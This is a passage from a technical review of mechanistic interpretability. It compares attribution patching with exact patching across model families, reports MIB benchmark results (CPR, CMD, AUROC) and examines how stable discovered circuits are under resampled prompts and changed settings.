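Larger models do not always have lower correlations. For MLP outputs, GPT-2 medium has a much higher correlation than GPT-2 small. Gemma-2 2B is larger than every GPT-2 and Pythia model tested, but has a correlation of 0.942 for attention outputs. Still, someone who compared only GPT-2 large with Gemma-2 2B would conclude that Gemma's architecture suits attribution patching much better, but would see almost no difference for attention outputs if they used GPT-2 small instead.

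GPT-2 medium, Pythia-410M and Qwen2-0.5B allow the fairest comparison of families in these data, because all three have 24 layers and roughly 350 to 500 million parameters. Plain attribution patching correlates with exact patching at 0.67 to 0.70 on their residual streams, 0.88 to 0.96 on their attention outputs and 0.50 to 0.72 on their MLP outputs. These differences between models are modest, even though Qwen2 has gated MLPs and RMSNorm and the other two have neither. The models also differ in their training data, and all are small, so a larger set of matched models could give a different result.

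Results from the same three models don't support the idea that Pythia's parallel sublayers make the estimates more accurate. Pythia-410M has the lowest correlation of the three for both attention and MLP outputs. It also has the highest errors of any model that Zhang and Wang tested on IOI and factual recall.

Agreement can also vary greatly between models built for the same purpose. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compared attribution patching with exact patching in two robot-control models and found a correlation of 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but no significant correlation (0.089) for π0.5. The patches replace attention outputs in the part of each model that generates movements, using corrupted versions of the robot's instructions.

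Some of the worst estimates in π0.5 come from instructions with a reversed direction, such as "right" in place of "left". At four layers, attribution patching estimates almost no effect, while exact patching measures a large one. Leaving out these instructions raises the rank correlation only from 0.10 to 0.25, so they explain only part of the poor agreement. The two models use different language models and feed the instructions into the movement generator differently, and either difference could be responsible.

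## Benchmarks that test the recovered circuit

Researchers test whether the top-ranked edges can produce a behaviour on their own by keeping those edges, putting corrupted values on all the others, and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, runs this test on one model from each of four families.

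### Tasks, models and corrupted prompts

MIB tests circuits on four tasks:

- IOI.
- Arithmetic: adding or subtracting two numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple choice: the prompt states the colour of an object and then asks for it, with four lettered options. The model needs no outside knowledge.
- ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge): school science questions with four options, divided into an Easy and a Challenge set.

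The models differ greatly in how often they generate the right answer:

| | IOI | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 37% | 29% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83% | 100% | 65% | 43% | 79% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 92% | 96% | 88% | 93% | 79% |

It makes little sense to look for a circuit behind a task that the model can't do. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives the cut-off as 75% accuracy. GPT-2 meets it only on IOI, and Qwen misses it by two points on ARC Easy. Llama is still included on IOI with 71% accuracy, presumably because it always ranks the right name above the wrong one, which is what the logit difference measures. Mueller and colleagues exclude Gemma and Qwen from arithmetic because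 both split numbers into single digits, so many answers take more than one token.

Eleven combinations of model and task remain, counting addition and subtraction as one task. Only IOI covers all four families. Each family has only one model, and the largest model has more than 60 times as many parameters as the smallest, so MIB can't separate the effect of family from that of size.

Every prompt comes with fixed corrupted versions, so that all methods use the same prompt pairs. For IOI circuits, a third name replaces the second mention of the giver. For arithmetic, two other random numbers usually replace the original ones.

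Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argued in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that small changes in how a researcher replaces the rest of the model can change a circuit's faithfulness score a lot. The score therefore reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit, which is the reason for fixing those choices. In an IOI example from Mueller and colleagues, if the corrupted prompt swaps in a random name, the circuit only has to score the right name above a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name.

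### From faithfulness to CPR and CMD

MIB measures the faithfulness of a circuit as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

where m is the logit difference and the empty circuit is the model with every component patched. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0 for the empty circuit. A circuit with a logit difference of 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75. A circuit that leaves out the parts that work against the right answer might reach 6, for a faithfulness of 1.5.

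A single circuit size would be an arbitrary choice, so Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes from the same scores, join the ten faithfulness values with straight lines, and measure two areas. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. Here are two invented methods:

| Edges kept | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
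|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Method B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

Between 20% and 50% of edges, method B has an average faithfulness of 1.75 over a width of 0.3, which adds 0.525 to its CPR. Adding up all nine intervals gives:

| | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Method B | 1.47 | 0.52 |

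Method B does much better on CPR because its circuits outperform the full model, while Method A does better on CMD because its circuits behave like the full model. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts of a model that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes.

The circuit sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the area is calculated on a linear one. The interval from 50% to 100% therefore makes up half of the score, while circuits with up to 2% of the edges together make up less than 2%. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, point out that a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 just because faithfulness must rise from about 0 to 1 over the last interval. The same curve has a CMD of about 0.75.

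The CMD can also be low even when small circuits fail completely. If every circuit with up to 5% of the edges had a faithfulness of 0, and every circuit with 10% or more had a faithfulness of 1, the CMD would be only 0.07. In GPT-2 small, 5% is about 1,600 edges, far more than anyone would want to interpret by hand.

### CMD results by family

The table gives the CMD of four attribution methods on MIB's public test prompts. All but the first column use corrupted prompts as the baseline. Random rankings score between 0.68 and 0.75.

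| Model | Task | EAP, mean baseline | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| | Multiple choice | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2 2B | IOI | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| | Multiple choice | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| | ARC Easy | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
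| Llama-3.1 8B | IOI | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | Arithmetic | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Multiple choice | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| | ARC Easy | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| | ARC Challenge | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

EAP does better with corrupted prompts than with mean activations in all eleven rows. On IOI in GPT-2, it scores 0.03 with corrupted prompts, 0.29 with mean activations and 0.30 with learned baselines (lower is better). But MIB also uses corrupted prompts when it tests the circuits, which favours methods that used them to find the circuits, and Mueller and colleagues expected the result for this reason. A test that filled in mean activations instead might well favour the mean baseline.

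On IOI in GPT-2, the three methods that use corrupted prompts all have a CMD of 0.03. In Qwen, plain EAP scores 0.15 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.02, so a researcher who compared the methods only on GPT-2 would have seen no reason to run the extra passes that EAP-IG-inputs needs. However, Zhang and Wang later reran six of MIB's combinations with the official evaluation code and got a CMD of 0.04 for plain EAP on Qwen's IOI task. Their other CMD scores for EAP and EAP-IG-inputs are within about 0.02 of the originals, so the 0.15 may come from some detail of the original run.

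In Llama, averaging the gradient along a path barely improves CMD. Plain EAP comes first on multiple choice and ARC Challenge, ties for first on IOI and ARC Easy, and is 0.01 behind on arithmetic. EAP-IG-activations, which takes by far the most compute of the three, has two to three times the CMD of plain EAP on both ARC sets. Again, one could not have predicted this from the GPT-2 results.

Some of these gaps are within the noise. The multiple-choice test has only 50 prompts. On ARC Easy in Llama, plain EAP and EAP-IG-inputs tie at 0.11 on the public prompts, but score 0.20 and 0.10 on a second, private set of the same size. The order on ARC Challenge is the same on the private set (0.19 and 0.22).

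Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs is the best method on average. Its lead on CMD is very small. It averages 0.068 over the eleven rows, compared with 0.075 for plain EAP. Replacing the original Qwen figure with Zhang and Wang's would put plain EAP slightly ahead, at 0.065.

### What CPR adds

EAP-IG-inputs has a much clearer advantage on CPR, where it beats plain EAP in all eleven combinations. The relative gap is largest on IOI in Qwen, where EAP-IG-inputs scores 1.63 and plain EAP scores 0.26, slightly below the random ranking's 0.28. This time Zhang and Wang's rerun gave similar scores, 1.64 and 0.27.

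Plain EAP does as badly as chance on CPR, even though its CMD is respectable. MIB ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. If the gradient at the clean prompt gives some important edges the wrong sign, they drop to the bottom of the CPR ranking but stay near the top of the CMD ranking. This would explain the scores, though nobody seems to have checked the signs directly. For plain EAP on Qwen, it is probably better to rank by absolute score.

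CPR scores should only be compared within one model and task, because the formula divides by the gap between the full model and the empty circuit, which varies across models and tasks. If a circuit beats the full model's logit difference by 3, its faithfulness is 2 when the gap is 3 but 1.3 when the gap is 10. On IOI, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 in Gemma and between 1.63 and 2.08 in the other three models. The higher score doesn't mean that the method works best in Gemma, where its CMD on IOI is the worst of the four.

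To deal with this, the public leaderboard also lists a second average of the scores after a sigmoid maps each one to between 0 and 1. This stops one combination from dominating the average, but it doesn't make the scores comparable.

The two metrics can also rank methods in opposite orders. MIB counts all the outgoing edges of every node in a circuit towards the circuit's size, so circuits made of whole nodes or neurons count as large and do badly on CMD. On multiple choice in Llama, a neuron-level version of attribution patching with integrated gradients has a CMD of 0.33, worse than the 0.14 of EAP-IG-inputs. But its CPR of 1.87 is the highest of any method in the original tests, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs.

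CPR may also depend more on the test prompts than CMD does. On ARC Challenge in Llama, the three EAP methods with corrupted prompts have CPRs of 0.63 to 0.98 on the public prompts but only 0.26 to 0.31 on the private ones, about the same as a random ranking. Their CMDs barely change. Mueller and colleagues don't comment on the drop, which could be due to an error in the table or the evaluation.

The remaining gaps in MIB's tables are due to limits on compute. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week, which ruled out exact edge patching on Gemma and Llama. Uniform Gradient Sampling, a method that learns which edges can be removed, ran out of memory on the same two models even with an 80-gigabyte GPU. The evidence on the most accurate methods therefore comes mostly from the two smallest models.

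### The 2025 shared task

Arad and colleagues organised a competition on MIB in 2025, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. The two most successful teams kept the existing EAP scores but combined or selected them differently.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores of several methods. Their best version combines EAP, EAP-IG-inputs, EAP-IG-activations and edge pruning. Edge pruning is a slower method that learns which edges to keep, and they started it from the EAP-IG-inputs scores.

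| | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPR, EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| CPR, ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| CMD, EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| CMD, ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The ensemble has no scores for Gemma or Llama, so it is unknown whether the improvement carries over to them.

Nikankin's team noticed that EAP-IG often gives the same edge a positive score on some samples of prompts and a negative score on others. Their method has three parts:

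1. Resample the training prompts many times, score the edges on each sample, and discard those whose sign is unstable.
2. Fill a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores and the rest with the highest absolute scores.
3. Choose the edges by integer linear programming, which searches for the best set as a whole, instead of adding them greedily one at a time.

This method has a CMD of 0.08 or less in eight of the nine combinations the team submitted, covering all four families. In the ninth, multiple choice in Llama, it scores 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.09 for plain EAP. The task has only 110 training prompts, which might make the resampling unreliable, but the method scores 0.07 in Gemma and 0.08 in Qwen with equally few. Its CPR for Llama is good, at 1.22. Arad and colleagues don't explain the 0.45, which shows that a method can work in three families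 and on other tasks in the fourth but still fail on one task there.

The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their method did very well on IOI in GPT-2 (CMD 0.02, CPR 2.24) but hardly better than chance in Qwen (CMD 0.57, CPR 0.35).

Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between these submissions and the older methods mean little. The results table is labelled as using the private prompts, but its scores for the older methods match the ones Mueller and colleagues published for the public prompts.

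### Entries from 2026

In September 2026, the leaderboard's first place belonged to Arora and colleagues' Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), with an average CPR of 5.6. The runner-up had 1.95. MAttr learns its scores by training:

1. Give every component or edge a score of zero.
2. Draw a random circuit size k and a pair of prompts.
3. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, so that higher scores get higher weights.
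4. Run the model with each component's output replaced by a mixture: its weight times its own output, plus the rest times its corrupted output.
5. Adjust the scores to increase the logit difference, and go back to step 2.

Arora and colleagues prove that after a single training step the scores are, on average, a form of integrated gradients, so one can think of EAP-IG as the first step of this procedure. Further training lets the scores reflect how components work together, which no single average of gradients can do.

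An average CPR of 5.6 also means that the circuits far overshoot the full model, as one would expect from training that maximizes the logit difference. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) tested the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released, made of whole heads and MLP layers. Their results imply an average CMD of about 0.92 over twelve combinations of model and task, worse than the 0.68 to 0.75 of random edge circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, JuntaLearner, averages about 0.24. The leaderboard's top entry selects edges instead of whole components, so its CMD may differ, but its CPR alone is no reason to think that its circuits behave like the model.

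Both groups propose new summaries that give small circuits more weight. Arora and colleagues count how often the circuit still ranks the right answer higher, so overshooting doesn't raise the score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cap faithfulness at 1 and average it over the logarithm of circuit size. For subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, they compare a ranking that works from the smallest circuits onwards with one whose faithfulness stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the components, then overshoots. The second ranking does slightly better on both CPR and CMD, but the first does better on their own score, by 0.76 to 0.59.

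Newer gradient rules have had fewer tests on MIB:

- **RelP.** *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient in EAP and EAP-IG-inputs with RelP's coefficients, tests the result on MIB's Llama tasks, and concludes that RelP works well for edges between heads and MLP layers. But it reports only the best of several RelP variants, and takes the scores of the older methods from Mueller and colleagues instead of rerunning them. Both choices favour RelP somewhat.
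- **GIM.** Arora and colleagues tuned and reran GIM along with other gradient methods, and found that MAttr had a significantly higher CPR than any of them.
- **Second-order corrections.** Zhang and Wang applied their five-step correction to every edge separately in GPT-2, Qwen and Gemma. It beat both EAP and EAP-IG-inputs on both metrics in five of six combinations. The exception was IOI in Gemma, where EAP-IG-inputs had a CPR of 3.29 and the correction only 2.15. The correction needs about ten backward passes for each edge, more than exact patching, so it is not a practical replacement for EAP.

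*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) adds a fifth family, Meta's older OPT models, to the comparison. Its method's CPR and CMD scores are comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG-inputs in GPT-2, Qwen, Llama and OPT.

### Models with a known circuit

CPR and CMD can't show whether a circuit contains the right edges, because nobody knows the full set for an ordinary language model. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to use a particular circuit. Gupta and colleagues published a collection of such models, InterpBench, in 2024. For MIB, Mueller and colleagues similarly trained a small transformer, with six layers of four heads each, to do IOI with a simplified version of the known circuit.

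These benchmarks score each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing should score 0.5.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, mean baseline | 0.78 |
| EAP, learned baseline | 0.77 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
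| Random | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

The ranking here is quite different from that on CMD. The mean baseline beats corrupted prompts, and EAP-IG-inputs scores slightly below plain EAP. This fits the idea that corrupted prompts do well on CMD partly because MIB also uses them in the test, an advantage they don't have here.

However, the top scores are too close to rank those methods with much confidence. Even averaged over three draws, the random ranking's score is 0.06 away from the expected 0.5, which is more than the gap between most neighbouring methods in the table.

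A bigger limitation is that the model is tiny, with 24 heads of 16 dimensions each, and its circuit is artificial. Mueller and colleagues note that hand-made circuits restrict this kind of benchmark to simple tasks. Training forces the computation into the chosen edges, whereas a real language model may spread it over many redundant parts, such as the backup heads in GPT-2. MIB's test also covers only one architecture, though researchers could train similar models with gated MLPs or grouped-query attention to see whether these features make circuits harder to recover.

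### When exact effects give worse circuits

Attribution patching approximates exact patching, so one would expect exact edge patching to find the best circuits. It does on IOI in GPT-2, but not in Qwen. Each cell gives CMD, then CPR:

| | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02, 2.30 | 0.49, 1.21 | 0.36, 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03, 1.20 | 0.15, 0.26 | 0.07, 0.85 |
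| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03, 1.85 | 0.02, 1.63 | 0.08, 1.16 |
| Five-step correction | 0.03, 2.24 | 0.02, 1.76 | 0.03, 1.33 |

Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which makes the scores noisier. It also measures the effect of each edge separately, and those effects may not predict what happens when thousands of edges change together.

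When two edges are redundant, exact patching gives each a score of zero, so the circuit may include neither and fail. EAP-IG-inputs splits the credit between them, which leads to a better circuit.

For Qwen, though, the results in the table suggest that the shortage of examples is the more likely explanation. Zhang and Wang's five-step correction also estimates the effect of each edge separately. On GPT-2 it scores almost the same as exact patching, as it should if it estimates the same effects accurately. On Qwen it does far better than exact patching on both tasks. If separate effects were a poor guide to Qwen's circuits, the correction should have failed too. This argument isn't conclusive, because Zhang and Wang checked the accuracy of their correction on heads, not edges. Like exact patching, the shared task's path method relies on real interventions, and it too succeeds on GPT-2 and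 fails on Qwen.

Exact patching has a much better record in tests on whole heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks. They measured how much performance remained with only the top heads intact, how much disappeared when they patched the top heads, and how much of that damage was specific to the task. The table gives averages over the fifteen combinations of model and task, using the score that favours small circuits. Higher values are better. The first three methods rank heads by signed score.

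| | Keeping the circuit | Removing the circuit | Removal, minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each head | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Exact patching outperforms both of its approximations, EAP and EAP-IG, on all three measures, and EAP outperforms EAP-IG, the reverse of their overall ranking in MIB. JuntaLearner patches whole sets of heads during training to capture their joint effects, but with one setting per model it is hardly better than exact patching. The separate effects of heads therefore seem to predict their joint effects reasonably well on these tasks. Exact patching is also practical for heads, since scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama took 97 minutes on the slowest task.

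EAP-IG's low score in the last column comes partly from Qwen3. On four of the five tasks, removing the heads it finds there destroys the behaviour about as well as removing those found by the best methods. On three tasks, however, removing them damages the other tasks more than the intended one. The same heads repeatedly rank at the top for different tasks, so EAP-IG may be picking out general-purpose parts of the model. Neither CPR nor CMD would reveal this, because keeping such heads in a circuit does no harm.

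Effects measured separately can still mislead badly in some cases. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an exact effect of 0.14 for the heads that normally copy the right name to the output and 0.74 for their backups, so an attribution method that reproduced these effects would rank the backups first. When they also held random sets of later heads at their clean values, so that those heads could not compensate, the order reversed, with effects of 1.16 for the normal heads and 0.60 for the backups.

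## Repeated runs with other samples, prompts and settings

A difference between circuits from two models is evidence about the models only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs on one of them. When two IOI circuits are found in Llama-3.2-1B with different samples of the same prompts, on average only 39% of the edges that appear in either circuit appear in both. If a circuit from the base model and one from its instruction-tuned version had an overlap of 40%, that would not be evidence that instruction tuning changed how the model does the task.

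These percentages are Jaccard indices. The Jaccard index is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, there are 140 distinct edges, so the index is 60/140, or 43%.

The index depends on the sizes of the circuits as well as their content. If two circuits each contain a random share p of the model's edges, their expected index is about p/(2 − p), which is 0.005 for 1% of edges and 0.18 for 30%. The index is always below 1 for circuits of different sizes. For example, it is only 0.20 for a 20-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-edge circuit.

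### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Their tasks were IOI, year completion and subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun. They ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset, drawing the prompts at random with replacement. They also repeated the process with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts.

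Each cell gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits, then the circuit error, which is the share of prompts where the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67, 0.11 | 0.88, 0.03 | 0.89, 0.01 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39, 0.66 | 0.86, 0.15 | 0.88, 0.16 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.34, 0.69 | 0.76, 0.22 | 0.74, 0.18 |
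| Year completion | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42, 0.21 | 0.74, 0.24 | 0.64, 0.22 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.33, 0.21 | 0.51, 0.18 | 0.85, 0.17 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00, 0.08 | 1.00, 0.06 | – |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.77 | – |
| | Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.69, 0.75 | 0.77, 0.74 | – |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if its average bootstrap overlap is above 0.8. Only GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-verb agreement meets this standard, and that circuit has a single edge.

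Circuits are less stable in Llama than in GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues attribute this to model size, but the two models also come from different families. Instruction tuning has little effect on stability under bootstrap resampling.

New datasets give much more stable circuits than bootstrap samples of one dataset, which is odd because bootstrapping is meant to imitate the variation between fresh samples of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual edges are to sampling noise. However, the base Llama's circuit error on IOI also falls from 0.66 to 0.15, and redrawing similar prompts should not cause such a drop. The new datasets probably differ from the original in some other way, such as their size or difficulty.

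### Changing the settings

Changing the method while keeping the data fixed can alter a circuit even more. The table shows seven circuits for year completion in the instruction-tuned Llama. The last column gives each circuit's overlap with the one in the first row, which Méloux and colleagues call the median circuit.

| Estimator | Aggregation | Baseline | Edges | Circuit error | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
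| EAP-IG-inputs | sum | mean | 28 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | sum | mean at each position | 33 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | sum | corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | median | corrupted prompt | 10 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG-activations | sum | corrupted prompt | 17 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| EAP | sum | corrupted prompt | 23 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Average of the gradients at both ends | sum | corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

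Some of these overlaps are low mainly because the circuits differ in size. Switching the baseline from the mean to a corrupted prompt gives an overlap of 0.57, or 16/28, so all 16 edges of the smaller circuit must be in the larger one. Aggregating by the median instead of the sum has a much bigger effect. The overlap is 0.09, so the two circuits, which have 10 and 28 edges, share only three.

All five circuits based on corrupted prompts have an error of 0.20, even though they contain different edges. The same pattern appears on IOI, where five circuits of 3 to 12 edges all have an error of 0.69. Perhaps circuits this small barely affect the output, so the error depends almost entirely on the baseline. If so, the equal errors don't show that the circuits explain the behaviour equally well, and we can learn little from these results about how stable a circuit would be if it were large enough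 to do the task.

The choice of edges is not arbitrary, though. Méloux and colleagues also varied several settings at once to produce 330 circuits for year completion in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The most common edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 92% of the circuits.

Another test created the corrupted input by adding random noise to GPT-2 small's token embeddings, at nine levels between 0.01 and 5. The overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. Each noise level is a different baseline, so a different circuit is not necessarily a mistake.

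### Where the variation comes from

Some variation would remain even with perfect estimates, because an edge can matter more on one prompt than on another. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts for IOI and year completion. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. They didn't compute exact effects for Llama, so it is unknown how much of its greater instability comes from variation in the exact effects.

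With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Both were generally lower than with exact patching, but the mean fell by more. For example, an edge might have exact effects of 2 ± 1 and estimates of 0.5 ± 0.6. If EAP shrank every effect by the same factor, the ratio of standard deviation to mean wouldn't change, so its relative error must vary between prompts.

Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation, but the edges selected can still differ between samples when a circuit keeps a fixed number of them. Suppose a circuit keeps the top 20 edges, and the 20th and 21st have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95. If the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean, each average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 5%. Assuming independent, normally distributed errors, the two edges swap places in 23% of samples. If the standard deviation equals the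 mean, as it might with EAP, they swap in 36%. An edge with an average effect of 3 would almost never drop out in either case. A circuit with many edges close to the cut-off can therefore change a lot between samples even though its strongest edges stay the same.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that this kind of instability can occur without gradient estimates. They mainly used ACDC, an older method that patches edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. In the largest of their five Pythia models, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits found with different samples of the same kind of prompt. The unstable edges also tended to be near the cut-off. When the researchers ranked all edges with EAP-IG, most edges that ACDC had found for only one kind of prompt were outside the top k, where k was the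 size of the ACDC circuit. Edges that ACDC had found for every kind of prompt were typically well inside the top k.

Several methods try to make the selection more stable, including the bootstrap filtering of edges in the 2025 shared task. *CIRCUS* (2026) counts how often each edge appears across many settings, and separates a stable core from edges that depend on the analyst's choices. *Certified Circuits* (2026) leaves borderline components unclassified. Its circuits were very stable across random seeds, but this result comes from image classification. For language models, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP, which gave more stable circuits than EAP-IG on GPT-2 and Pythia models, with comparable faithfulness.

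### Consistent components, inconsistent neurons

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Méloux and colleagues, since they find that circuits made of heads and MLP layers are highly consistent. They studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, along with Qwen3 4B. Their tasks were IOI, addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and both ARC sets. They proceeded as follows:

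1. Score every component on a single example, with EAP-IG or RelP.
2. Keep the top 10% as that example's circuit.
3. Repeat for 1,000 examples of the task.
4. Define the task circuit as the components that appear in at least half of the 1,000 circuits.
5. Calculate what share of each example's circuit belongs to the task circuit, and average over the examples. They call this share reuse.

Median reuse across models and tasks was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP for attention heads and MLP layers. For single MLP neurons, it was only 3.9% and 4.5%, respectively.

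Part of the disagreement with Méloux and colleagues comes from using different measures of overlap. If a task circuit has 110 components and each appears independently in 80% of the examples, each example's circuit contains about 88 of them. If it also contains 12 others that rarely recur, reuse is 88%. But two of these circuits share only about 70 components, so their Jaccard index is 70/130 = 0.54.

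Reuse also depends on the threshold in step 4. With EAP-IG, mean reuse falls to 60.8% if a component must appear in 85% of the examples, and to 38.5% if it must appear in all of them.

The type of unit probably matters most, because Li and Subramani changed it from components to neurons while keeping the same models, tasks and scoring methods. Edges may also be less consistent than components, since a component can stay in a circuit while its edges change. *CircuitSteer* (2026) compared nodes and edges in Gemma 2 2B, using learned features as the nodes. Across two samples of prompts, nodes overlapped slightly more than edges (0.86 versus 0.77 on one task and 0.62 versus 0.58 on another).

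Li and Subramani compare single examples, while Méloux and colleagues compare circuits based on whole datasets. Circuits based on whole datasets should be more stable, so one would expect the opposite result.

#### How specific the circuits are

A component can also recur across examples because the model needs it for every task. Li and Subramani test for this by measuring how much accuracy on a task falls when they remove that task's own circuit, then subtracting the average fall when they remove the other five tasks' circuits instead. If the falls are 60 and 58 points, the specificity gap is 2 points. The table gives the average gap over the six tasks.

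| Model | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |

In all three families, removing the components EAP-IG finds for another task damages a task about as much as removing the components it finds for that task. The components RelP finds are somewhat task-specific in Gemma but not in Llama or Qwen. Neuron circuits are much more task-specific in every model, although few of their neurons recur from one example to the next.

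Gemma's component circuits have especially high reuse, at 91–100% on every task in the base model under EAP-IG. This mostly reflects EAP-IG's tendency to rank MLP layers highly, and is only weak evidence that the model processes each example in the same way. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP layers and 208 heads, so the top 10% is about 24 components. With EAP-IG, between 20 and 24 of these are MLP layers, depending on the task. Even if 22 MLP layers were picked at random for each example, each layer would appear in 85% of the circuits. The task circuit would then contain all 26, and reuse would be at least 92%.

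Circuits can differ more between methods than between tasks. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task have an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Li and Subramani patch in opposite directions with the two methods, so some of the disagreement may come from estimating different exact effects. Still, a researcher who used EAP-IG on one model and RelP on another could mistake a difference between methods for a difference between models.

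Consistency also changes during training. Li and Subramani tracked OLMo-2-1B across its published checkpoints, counting a component as reused only if it appeared in at least 95% of examples. Reuse was 44–67% during the first 32 billion training tokens, but between 0% and 26% for most of the main training run of about 4 trillion tokens. Two models from different families could therefore differ in consistency partly because one has had more training.

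### Can different circuits share a mechanism?

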